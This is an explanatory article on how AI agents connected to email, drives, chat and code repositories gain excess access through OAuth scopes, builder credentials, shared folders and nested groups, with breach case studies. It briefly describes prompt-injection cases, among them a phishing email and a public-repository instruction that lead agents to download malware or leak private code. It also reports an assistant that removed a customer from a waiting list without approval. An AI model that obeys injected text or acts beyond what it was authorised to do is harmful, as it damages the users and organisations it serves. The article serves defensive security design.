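# How AI agents connected to workplace tools gain more access than anyone intended

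## Permissions, agents and permission creep

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and credentials and chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Companies connect agents to email, shared drives, chat, customer records and code repositories, which often lets them read, change or send far more than their tasks require. Permission creep is the growth of this excess access without anyone deciding how much access the agent should have in total. Human employees have had the same problem for decades, and much of what people know about permission creep in agents builds on that experience.

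A hypothetical mid-sized company sets up a renewals assistant, which finds contracts that are about to expire, checks them against customer records and posts a reminder for the sales team. The assistant needs three permissions: to read one folder, to read one type of customer record and to post in one chat channel. But the staff who switch it on see three connectors and consent screens that name four scopes.

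| Connector | What the task needs | Scopes on the consent screen |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Read one folder | Read files |
| Customer records | Read one type of record | Read customer records; write customer records |
| Chat | Post in one channel | Post in chat |

The task doesn't require write access to customer records. The other permissions are the right kind but too broad, because "read files" isn't limited to a specific folder and "post in chat" isn't limited to a specific channel.

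### The basic terms

A connector is software that links an agent to a workplace tool. Many connectors are servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools. A permission is an allowed operation on a resource. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) represents it as a pair of operation and resource, so reading the contracts folder is one permission and writing to it is another. A grant is a decision that gives one or more permissions to a person, agent or application. A scope is a category of access that an OAuth consent screen names and a token carries. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use the permissions.

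A token's scope can give an agent far more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, through an older type of token with a broad scope called "repo". The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools on that repository. If the user can access 30 repositories, the assistant can use about 1,200 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task requires two.

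An agent's effective reach is every permission it can exercise, directly or through any identity, group, credential or tool available to it. The excess is every permission within that reach that the task doesn't need. The renewals assistant needs three permissions. Working out its effective reach requires a map of the company's groups, shares and credentials, which no consent screen provides.

Prompt injection is text in the content an agent reads that leads it to take actions its user did not ask for. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The renewals assistant could be exposed to prompt injection because customers write parts of the contracts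 it reads.

### Least privilege, and employees who keep old access

Excess access can be measured against the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, more than to stop attackers. Least privilege also leaves fewer programs to audit when misuse is suspected. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

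The same paper contains an early version of the question behind effective reach: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on.

The principle covers programs as well as people, so it applies to agents. The difficulty is that someone has to define each job and decide what access it requires. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed doing this through roles. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as bank teller or pharmacist, and then moves people in and out of roles. When someone's function changes, they wrote, the administrator can easily delete the old memberships and grant new ones.

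When employees change roles, companies reliably grant the new permissions, because the employees can't work without them, but they are less reliable about removing the old ones. Security Magazine uses the term "entitlement creep" for what happens when somebody handles these changes by hand and forgets to remove the earlier access, so that unneeded permissions pile up over the years. A payroll clerk who moves to sales may still be able to open the payroll folder long afterwards.

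Forgetting is easy when roles change often. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier, 2009) reports research by Eric Johnson of Dartmouth's business school, in which one business group of 3,000 people made 1,000 role changes in three months. At that pace, the average employee would change roles more than once a year. Schneier adds that organisations generally don't know who holds which role, and that giving someone a whole file cabinet is much easier than picking out the files they need.

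Excess access is also harder to notice than missing access. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people quickly detect a protection mechanism that wrongly refuses access, but may not notice one that wrongly allows it in normal use. Similarly, employees who change jobs complain promptly when they can't open a folder they need, but don't report that they can still open folders they no longer need.

The number of employees with too much access is harder to establish. TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* reports a claim by the software company CloudEagle.ai that half of enterprise staff have excessive privileges. The company surveyed 1,000 chief information and security officers, so the figure is better read as the impression of executives than as a count of permissions.

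### What changes when the holder is an agent

People never use most of the surplus access they hold, which is why it persists, according to Parkinson and colleagues. Controls outside the permission table also restrain people. In *What's Wrong with Access Control in the Real World?*, Sinclair and Smith point to the social incentives and psychological motives that governed access before resources became electronic, which computer security tends to leave out. The former payroll clerk has probably forgotten the folder, or would not want to explain to a colleague why she had it open.

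An agent can find and read files without being told where they are. When the renewals assistant looks for a customer's contract, the drive connector can search every file the credential opens and return whatever matches. The results can include the signed copy and an old draft from a folder the assistant's designers have never heard of. Some employees snoop, and a determined one can search a drive just as thoroughly, but an agent searches broadly as part of its ordinary work.

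A person copying thousands of customer records by hand would take long enough for someone to notice, but an agent calling tools in a loop could finish before anyone did. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring, so malicious behaviour or errors may go unseen.

Permissions can also creep faster with agents, because employees accumulate leftover access when they change jobs, while an agent can do so from one step to the next. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "privilege creep" for access that stays reachable within a single task after the last step that justified it. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, receiving each permission when it needs it. If nothing removes the earlier permissions, the agent can still read the file and change the setting while it sends the message. A check on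 each call finds nothing wrong, because every call was legitimate when the agent made it.

The older methods work poorly for agents mainly because an agent chooses its own way to reach the goal. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out that requesting permissions at installation assumes people know beforehand which resources an application will need, which they often don't with an agent.

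The permissions a task requires depend on the plan for carrying it out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report. It can process a set of approved records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If both plans produce an equally good report, the task can be done without the second plan's permissions, even though that plan may need every one of them. Calculating *N* therefore requires comparing plans. For the renewals assistant, the plan with three permissions is enough, so any further permission counts as excess, even if the assistant finds a use for it.

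In a small incident in August 2026, an AI assistant acted in a way its user had not foreseen. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, reported that the assistant modified an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for the booking but had not explicitly approved the removal. Software practitioners describe milder cases. In the interviews behind *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), agents had not necessarily exceeded the permissions people gave them, but they did more with those permissions than people expected. In the accompanying survey, 56.1% of respondents said they wanted finer-grained controls over permissions or resources.

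### Every grant has an approver and the total has none

Suppose the drive's administrator approved the renewals assistant's file connector, the head of sales operations approved its customer records connector, and a team lead added it to chat. Each could defend their own decision, but none of them decided that one piece of software should be able to search the company's files, rewrite its customer records and post the results for colleagues to read.

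Microsoft describes the same pattern in its advice on agent identities. If an agent can use a company's email, files, support tickets and code, each connection may seem harmless on its own, but together they allow actions that "no one explicitly authorized as a whole". An agent's access also grows over time. A team gives an agent a broad reader role because its first use only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, grants wider access than intended and moves on. Microsoft presents these patterns as common but gives no figures, though they are consistent with what Schneier reported about employees.

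An agent's reach is emergent in the modest sense that it results from many decisions, none of which was about the agent's total access. Anyone with a complete record of the grants, groups and credentials could compute that total.

The person who approves an agent's last connector may not see its total access. The consent screen lists only the new scopes, and the earlier grants may sit in systems that other people run. NIST, the US standards institute, describes access at financial firms as spread over separate systems, some controlled by various business-unit managers. On paper, approving the last connector implies approving the total, since the earlier grants could be looked up, but that approval becomes outdated when a colleague expands the agent's access by changing a group or a shared folder, without touching the agent.

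Agents can together exceed what a user authorised even when each stays within its own limits. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two other agents and permits each of them to buy one, so together they can buy two. The Australian Signals Directorate says more generally that risks in these systems often come from interactions between components rather than isolated flaws, so analysing one component at a time is insufficient.

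### Flaws, thefts and disobedience

Permission creep happens while every access check works as configured. It is easily confused with the events that make it harmful, such as a software flaw letting somebody past a check that should have stopped them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack it calls "capability creep", in which an agent accumulates access over a chain of tool calls. The attack exploits no software vulnerability that could be patched, since every call is authorised and only their combined effect exceeds what anyone intended.

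Excess permissions increase the damage an attacker can do with a stolen password or token, or by taking over a tool the agent relies on, even though they don't cause the breach itself. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments. The actions look legitimate in the audit logs because a trusted agent carried them out.

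Excess access can also cause harm when an agent follows its instructions. The same guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to do so. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, which its permissions allow.

Disobedience, theft and flaws can still affect an agent that holds only the permissions it needs, but they can do less harm. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a contract and the renewals assistant follows it. With only its three permissions, the assistant could post something false or confidential in one channel. With the four scopes from the consent screens, it could also alter customer records. An agent's blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the company's safeguards in place, and it needs to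 be measured separately. Better instructions might make the assistant less likely to obey the hidden text, but they would not remove its write access.

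## How connecting a tool gives an agent authority

Connecting the renewals assistant to the shared drive can take one click on a consent screen. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without a user's password. Before OAuth, people gave outside applications their passwords. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks: the application got far more access than it needed, the owner couldn't limit how long the access lasted, and cutting off one application meant changing the password, which cut off all the others too. OAuth replaces the password with a token that has a scope and a lifetime.

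How much an agent can do with a token depends on the token's scopes and on whose permissions it draws on.

### From request to revocation

For connectors that run over the web, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies how the assistant's software requests access. The software first sends the drive's MCP server a request without a token, and the server refuses it. The refusal should include the scope that the request needs, such as "files:read", and the software should then ask for that scope. If the refusal includes no scope, the software asks for every scope on a list that the server publishes. Under the standard, this list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the server's developers write it. If they include every scope, new connections may request all of them by default.

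The software then opens a browser page where a person signs in and sees the consent screen. According to Microsoft, the key details on this screen are the permissions the application requests and information about its publisher. Whoever connects the renewals assistant to the drive would see "read files" and the software maker's name, but not how many files the permission covers, which other tools the assistant can already use, or what colleagues will later ask it to do.

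Some users never see the consent screen. On Microsoft's platform, an administrator can consent for the whole organisation, and the owner of a service can preauthorise an application for certain permissions so that users aren't prompted to approve them. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that administrators can also require an administrator's consent for everything, or let employees approve only applications from verified publishers.

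Once the person agrees, the software receives a code and exchanges it for an access token, and often a refresh token. Access tokens are typically bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, *Beyond OAuth*, 2026). The service requires no further proof of who is calling or why.

The software attaches the access token to every tool call. The server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and has scopes that cover the operation. If the scope is "read files", the server allows a search for one customer's contract as well as a download of every file the token can open. The Agentic AI Foundation observes that OAuth records consent once, but the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the person did not foresee.

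When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects the call, and the software can request a new token that includes the scope. Under the Model Context Protocol, the software is supposed to request the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions other operations need. A person may have to approve the new token, but the procedure has no step for removing a scope that the agent no longer needs.

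An agent's access often outlasts its access token. To renew access, the software sends a refresh token to the authorisation server, which issues a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. Nobody has to approve the renewal, so a connection can last for years even if each access token lasts only an hour.

The connection ends when the refresh token stops working or when a user, an administrator or the service revokes the tokens. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that OAuth tokens can remain valid after a password change, and that organisations rarely audit them after the first approval. Revoking the tokens can't bring back data that somebody has already copied.

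There may be a second credential that the consent screen doesn't cover. An MCP server often passes the agent's requests on to another service, such as GitHub or Salesforce, and has to sign in there too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), reports that MCP has not fully standardised this second sign-in, so developers often rely on custom code. The person may have approved narrow access to the MCP server while the server holds a credential that gives it much broader access to the service behind it.

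### Whose permissions the agent uses

A company can let the renewals assistant act as whoever is using it, as the person who built it, through a service account shared with other programs, or under its own identity. The same scope can give the assistant access to very different amounts of data depending on which of these the company chooses.

When the assistant acts as the current user, its access is delegated. Microsoft states the rule for delegated access as an intersection: the application can do only what its own permissions and the user's permissions both allow. If *S* is the set of permissions that the token's scopes cover and *U* is the set that the user holds, then

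reach through the connector = *S* ∩ *U*

An assistant with its own identity has no user whose permissions could narrow its access. If *G* is the set of permissions that the company has granted to the identity, then

reach through the connector = *G*

Microsoft's Files.Read.All can be granted as a delegated permission, which lets an application read the files that the signed-in user can open. It can also be granted as an application permission, which the application uses without a user and which lets it read every file in the organisation. Suppose the company's drive holds 200,000 files, a salesperson can open 12,000 of them, and the assistant needs only the 300 in the contracts folder. With Files.Read.All, the assistant can read 12,000 files when it acts for the salesperson and all 200,000 when it acts as itself.

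The intersection gives little protection when the user has broad access. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* gives the example of a permission to update user profiles. An application with this permission can change only the user's own profile when it acts for an ordinary employee, but it can change everyone's when it acts for an application administrator. The user's access can also grow after the consent, for instance when a colleague adds the user to a group or shares a folder, and the same token then gives the application access to more.

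Delegated access is also a poor choice for automation that must run with no user signed in, according to Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*. The renewals assistant, for example, might well check contracts overnight, when it has no signed-in user to act for.

The employee who builds the assistant can easily get around this by connecting it with their own account and leaving it running for everyone. The assistant's reach is still an intersection, but it now depends on the builder's permissions, no matter who is asking. A new salesperson who can't open the legal team's folder could ask the assistant about a document in it and get an answer, because the builder can open the folder. The drive's log may show only the builder's name. If the builder moves to another department, the assistant either stops working or keeps using access that its builder no longer needs.

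Builders can end up with this arrangement without noticing. Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Local connectors, which communicate with the agent through a program's standard input and output, should skip the OAuth flow under the protocol and use whatever credentials are available to the program on that machine. These often belong to the person who set up the connector, and it can use them without a new consent screen.

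A shared service account belongs to no particular person, and several programs use it, so it needs enough access for all of them. If the renewals assistant shares an account with a program that exports invoices, the assistant can read invoices. It is also hard to remove permissions from a shared account, because removing one for one program may break another, and the log may not show which program used a given permission.

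Giving the agent its own identity solves several of these problems. The company can see in the log what the agent did, and can shut it off without disturbing a person or another program. Parkinson and colleagues note that industry guidance recommends a dedicated identity with a specific scope. The scope is easy to overlook, but a dedicated identity limits the assistant to the contracts folder only if somebody grants it access to that folder and nothing else. On Microsoft's platform, application permissions generally need consent from an administrator, who should understand the risk, but a careless approval can give the agent access to the whole organisation's files.

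| Whose permissions the agent uses | Reach through one connector | What widens it |
|---|---|---|
| The current user's | What the scopes and the user's permissions both allow | The user gains access to something |
| The builder's | What the scopes and the builder's permissions both allow, whoever asks | The builder gains access to something |
| A shared service account's | Everything the account may do | Any program on the account needs more |
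| The agent's own | Everything the agent's identity may do | Somebody grants the agent more |

Agents don't always fit one row. South describes agents that switch between working independently and acting for a user, and argues that an agent acting for someone should prove what that person delegated to it while remaining identifiable as an agent. At present, the services an agent calls often can't distinguish it from its user. Agents that work for a whole team are harder to accommodate because the members of a chat channel may have different permissions, and South found no popular protocol that supports an agent they all share.

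### Why scopes are coarse

A service's developers define its scopes before anyone has a particular task in mind, so a scope usually names a kind of operation. Sharma and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the agent's token also permits a transfer of $5,000 to somebody else. When the researchers simulated calls that changed the amount or the recipient, every one passed the scope check. This was inevitable because a scope check doesn't cover amounts or recipients.

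More detailed scopes only partly restrict what an agent can do. A scope for transfers up to $500 would still let an agent send $499 to a stranger. Specifying the recipient and the source account as well multiplies the number of possible scopes. Ten bands of amounts, fifty recipients and four accounts make 2,000. Some values also aren't known when the user gives consent. If the task is to transfer a quarter of a bank balance, the amount isn't known until the agent looks up the balance.

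An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request permission for one exact payment. Sharma and colleagues object that the user would then have to approve every call, and that people faced with a stream of low-level requests turn on automatic approval. As some evidence that people rarely refuse, Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't show how many of those requests should have been refused, so users may have approved carelessly, or the agent may have mostly asked for reasonable things.

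Sharma and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and that refining scopes will not remove it. This argument is convincing for payments. Access to files and code repositories is easier to limit, because they usually exist before the task begins and can be specified in a token.

Parkinson and colleagues connect a coding assistant to GitHub to summarise issues. The task needs two tools, but the assistant's classic token with the "repo" scope exposes about 40. For a user with 30 repositories, that makes about 1,200 combinations of tool and repository. About 480 of these involve the 16 tools that can write, none of which the task needs.

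An attacker can exploit this extra access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack.

The next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. The user can create a new token each time, which is tedious, or create one token broad enough for everything, which brings back most of the original problem. Software could instead issue a separate token for each task. The renewals assistant is easier to restrict because it does the same job every day. If the drive allows access to be limited to a single folder, somebody can set that up once.

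### Vercel and Context.ai

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems. The attack began with an AI tool that Vercel had never bought.

The tool came from Context.ai, which in June 2025 had released an office suite with AI agents that helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai also says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant this broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace, which provides email and file storage. Context.ai had an obvious interest in saying so, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't address the claim.

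Context.ai then lost control of the token. Trend Micro traces the loss to about February 2026, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole login credentials. In March an intruder entered the company's Amazon Web Services environment. Context.ai detected the intrusion, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and closed the environment. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers that held the tokens would not by itself have revoked them.

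One of the tokens gave the attacker access to Vercel's Google Workspace. In its security bulletin, Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into their Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into a Vercel environment and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosted program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. The attacker could read variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Trend Micro points out that this marking was off by default, so it protected only customers who had turned it on.

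Neither company has explained how a token that an employee gave to an office tool led to control of the whole Workspace account. Trend Micro also notes that nobody has disclosed exactly how the attacker got from that account into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel at first identified a limited group of affected customers, later found a few more, and closed the incident on 16 October.

The stolen token carried valid access. An employee had granted that access, the company's settings had apparently allowed it, and Google Workspace accepted the token. Neither company's account of the incident suggests that an agent misbehaved. The employee had given an agent service broad authority over a work account, and the attacker could use that authority without any agent running. Vercel's customers lost keys because an employee had connected to a company that most of those customers had probably never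 heard of.

### Salesloft Drift

Attackers had already done much the same on a larger scale in August 2025, using tokens that belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

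The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims and published a detailed account. Visitors to Cloudflare's website used Drift to contact the company, and Drift was connected to Salesforce, where Cloudflare kept its customer support cases. On 12 August the attacker used the connection's stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system and list the types of record it contained. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes.

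Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious activity involving them, but replaced them all. Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce connections on 20 August, three days after the export. Cloudflare doesn't say which permissions the connection needed, but a website chat tool seems unlikely to need to export every support case.

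As at Vercel, the attackers relied on access that the victims had approved. Google's investigators found that the thefts did not stem from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*).

The two incidents differ in whose permissions the stolen tokens used. Cloudflare says it later disabled a "Drift user account", which suggests that the chat tool had its own identity in Salesforce. That identity could read support cases from across the company. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection, but Larsen and colleagues stress that these could open only the Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. The stolen Vercel token was likewise tied to one employee, but this limit didn't contain the attack because the attackers could reach other systems through the employee's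 account.

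## How shared folders, groups and inherited permissions widen access

When the renewals assistant acts for a salesperson, it can read any file she can open, as long as the token's scopes cover it. She can open most of those files through shares, folders, groups and links that colleagues control, not because she or the people who set up the assistant chose those files. Most of those colleagues have never heard of the assistant.

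### How a file gets its readers

An owner can share a file directly with named people, but many files get most of their readers from the folder they sit in. Microsoft says that in SharePoint, which stores files for Microsoft 365, a file takes its permissions from its folder, the folder from its library, and the library from its site. Google Drive works similarly. Google says that when somebody moves a folder into another folder, every file inside inherits the new parent's permissions. Tidying up a drive can therefore give several hundred files new readers.

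A person can often reach the same file by more than one route, and the most permissive route determines what they can do with it. In Microsoft's example, an owner reduces someone's direct permission to view-only, but that person can still edit the file if a link to it allows editing. To remove edit access, the owner has to find and change every source of it.

The two services differ most when a shared folder contains something that fewer people should see. SharePoint lets a single file have its own permissions, which Microsoft calls breaking inheritance. Users often do this without meaning to, because sharing one document automatically breaks its inheritance. SharePoint then copies the folder's current permissions to the document and adds the new readers. Microsoft says that later changes to the folder's permissions don't apply to the document, but it also says on the same help page that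 removing a person's permissions from a library removes them from items with broken inheritance.

Breaking inheritance doesn't reliably keep new readers out either. Microsoft's *Sharing SharePoint folder items with unique permissions* explains that in current versions, sharing a folder also shares the items inside that have their own permissions, and only adds access. Suppose a project folder holds a salary file that only two managers can open. If one of them shares the folder with the project team, the team can read the salary file too, unless an owner has turned on a control that blocks such updates.

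Anyone with access to a Google Drive folder has at least the same access to everything in it, according to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*. The one exception is a folder with "limited access", which only its owner and people added to it directly can open. In September 2025 Google stopped letting users restrict a single file inside a shared folder, a change announced in *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025). To hide one file, users now have to put it in a limited-access folder or move it out of the shared folder. Google began moving the old restrictions to the limited-access setting in April 2026, and its *Migration update on restricted access items* (2026) says this did not change who could see the files.

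Google's rule makes it easier to predict who can read a file, but a related change lets people other than the file's owner widen access. An owner can stop editors from sharing a file. But if the owner then puts that file in a shared folder, any change anyone makes to the folder's access now applies to the file too. Before September 2025, only changes by the file's owner had this effect.

One way to share something with the whole company in Microsoft 365 is through a built-in group, "Everyone except external users", which gives every employee access at once. According to Microsoft's *"Everyone except external users" group is removed*, the site of a public group includes this built-in group by default, so a team that chooses "public" when it sets up a site opens the site to the whole company.

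A "People in your organization" link works only for employees who have it. Microsoft says the file doesn't appear in an employee's search results or become available to Copilot, its workplace assistant, until that employee opens the link. However, if the sender emails the link or posts it in a Teams chat, Microsoft's software automatically activates it for up to 100 individual recipients. An agent acting for one of them could then find a file that the recipient never clicked on. When a file is shared company-wide on Google Drive, a setting determines whether people can find it through search.

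### How a change to a group reaches the agent

Companies put groups inside other groups to save work. If a department's group contains its teams' groups, a new employee needs to be added only once. When somebody shares a Google Drive file with the outer group, members of the inner groups can open it too. According to Google's *Add a group to another group*, these people don't appear as members of the outer group. If the outer group is internal, however, inner-group members from outside the company don't get access to the file.

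Suppose a salesperson at the hypothetical company can open 12,000 files, and the renewals assistant acts for her. A finance analyst wants the sales team to see a forecast, so he adds the "Sales" group to the "Planning" group, which can open the forecast. The Planning group can also open 2,999 other files, including a draft reorganisation plan. If the salesperson couldn't open any of these before, the assistant can now read 15,000 files, although it still needs only 300.

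Nobody changed the assistant's token, scopes or settings. The forecast's sharing settings show the Planning group, so anyone checking them has to open that group and then the Sales group to find the salesperson. The assistant isn't listed even there, because it is using her access. Google's *Use new APIs to understand and audit group memberships* (2020) acknowledges that nested groups can make it hard to understand who ultimately has access and why.

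Whether the same change would work on Microsoft 365 depends on the kinds of group and the service. In a Microsoft support answer, *Are nested groups inside azure active directory work in SharePoint online*, CaseyYang-MSFT (2022) says that nested groups work for SharePoint site permissions if both are security groups, but that Microsoft doesn't support security groups inside Microsoft 365 groups. Yet Entra Diff, which tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, reproduces a note in *Learn About Groups* (2026) that only members of the parent group get access to shared resources. An administrator would do better to test a real account than to rely on either statement.

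Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Enables Blocking for Nested Security Groups* (2026) describes a new property in Microsoft's Entra ID that prevents a security group from containing other groups or joining one. In tests, administrators could set it only when creating the group, so it doesn't help with a company's existing groups.

A group can widen access even more when the agent uses its builder's account. *Overpermissioned AI Agents* (Aman A., 2026), written for the security vendor Obsidian Security, gives an example. Someone builds an agent to read one SharePoint library and connects it with their own credentials. The builder belongs to a security group that can read every SharePoint site in the company, including those with personnel records and merger documents, so the agent can read them too. The agent's configuration page still shows only one library. The example is an illustration,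 and Obsidian sells tools for finding such agents, but the access it describes follows from the ordinary rules for groups and builder credentials.

### Files that people could open but never found

Most employees never go through the thousands of files they can open. They know a few folders and follow links from colleagues. Keyword search can turn up unfamiliar files, but the person has to think of words that appear in them.

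Many agents search by meaning rather than by exact words. The search software converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts a question the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest. A salesperson might ask the renewals assistant why a customer is getting a smaller discount this year, and get back part of a memo called "Q3 notes" about the customer's financial trouble. She has permission to read the memo but would not have known to look for it.

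Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* describes the same effect with personnel documents on a site open to all employees. People may overlook the documents when they have to navigate to the site to find them, but Copilot can return them when someone asks a matching question. Microsoft stresses that Copilot works within each user's existing permissions.

Some data exists on how much companies overshare, but it isn't very good. Shadow AI Watch cites an analysis of 717 organisations by the security company Varonis. It found an average of more than 27,000 active sharing links in Microsoft 365, about half of them open to every employee, and that every employee could reach 10% of the organisation's cloud data. The figures probably date from around 2022, and Varonis sells software that addresses the problem. The number of links also overstates what an agent would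 find, because a company-wide link doesn't make a file searchable for people who haven't activated the link.

At a much smaller scale, the IT provider iFeelTech checked a 25-person company before it turned on Copilot. It found 14 sites or folders open to all staff, four of which held personnel, financial or legal content. An ordinary user could get payroll summaries and legal correspondence by asking Copilot. One small company is little evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that a firm can have it without a complicated hierarchy of groups.

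### Microsoft's advice before deploying Copilot

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations face when they deploy Copilot. Elsewhere, it attributes most internal oversharing to configuration rather than malice, citing causes such as sites open to everyone and sharing options that default to the whole company.

Microsoft advises administrators to start by finding the worst cases, using reports on sites that have very large audiences, broken inheritance, sensitive content or no owner. In August 2026 it added a report that lists individual files open to everyone in the company.

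Administrators can then temporarily restrict a risky site while its owner fixes the permissions. Microsoft says one setting keeps the site's content out of Copilot and company-wide search without changing who has access. A stricter policy limits access to a named group. The owner reviews who has access, removes the people, groups and links that shouldn't be there, and corrects broken permission inheritance. Administrators then lift the restriction.

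To keep the problem from returning, Microsoft suggests changing the default link from the whole company to specific people, and hiding the "Everyone except external users" group from the box where employees choose whom to share with. Since March 2026, administrators have also been able to make company-wide links expire, but according to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*, nothing changes until they set a policy. Companies that want to start cautiously can run a pilot with a few users and only low-risk content, according to *From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024) on Microsoft's blog. Microsoft also recommends repeating the assessment because people keep creating files, joining groups and sending links.

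Correcting the permissions helps with any agent that relies on them. Hiding a site from Copilot may not stop other companies' agents, which can read SharePoint through their own connectors, using the access of whoever signed in. A Microsoft white paper argues that such connectors increase the risk of data leaving the company and of software bypassing the company's policies. Microsoft has a commercial reason to say this, but a company that relies on hiding sites from Copilot should still check what its other agents can open.

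### Is the agent to blame?

The problem is largely an old fault that the agent reveals. If a salesperson can open the payroll folder, somebody set its permissions wrongly, and she could have found it without any AI. The permissions need fixing whether or not the company uses agents, because keeping Copilot switched off would still leave the folder open to a curious employee or an intruder.

But the difficulty of finding the folder did protect it, even if nobody planned it that way. A team that opened its site to the whole company five years ago may have made a reasonable choice, because hardly anyone else would visit. The same setting is a worse choice once every employee has an assistant that searches the site whenever a question seems relevant. Microsoft warns that an attacker who takes over one account can use the AI to search every document the account can reach.

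The reply also assumes that the person with access is the only one who reads the answer.

### Answering people who have less access

An agent can disclose confidential information even when every file has the right permissions. South, in the paper for the OpenID Foundation, imagines a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, so it can see salary data that other members of the channel are not allowed to see. If one of them asks a question that touches on pay, the agent may look up the salaries and post them in the channel.

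The file service checks whether the finance chief may open the salary file, and correctly allows it. The disclosure happens afterwards, when the agent posts what it has read, so fixing the file's permissions would not prevent it.

To avoid it, the agent would have to use only what every member of the channel may see. This extends the rule for delegated access, *S* ∩ *U*, from one user to the channel's *n* members:

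safe reach in the channel = *S* ∩ *U*₁ ∩ *U*₂ ∩ … ∩ *U*ₙ

OAuth has no standard way to apply this rule, because it was designed to let software act for one person with some of that person's permissions. When the agent presents the finance chief's token, the file service receives no information about who will read the answer. The chat service has a list of who is in the channel, but no record of which files each of them can open. Every member could sign in and authorise the agent, but that would produce a separate token for each person, and the agent's developers would have to write their own software to work out which permissions all the tokens share.

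South suggests that more detailed authorisation systems could help, including ones that base access on the attributes of people and resources, but warns that they are complex to implement. Under the rule, if a contractor who can open only 50 files joins a channel of 20 employees, the agent can use at most those 50 files for everyone in the channel. A company might well decide that an agent this limited is useless and let it keep the finance chief's access.

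The renewals assistant is a simpler case because it needs only one folder of contracts and one type of customer record. The company could give it an identity that can read only those, and limit its channel to people who are also allowed to read them. Someone would have to check this whenever a new person joined the channel, and if the chat tool lets newcomers read old messages, the check would have to cover those too.

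## How permissions in separate tools combine

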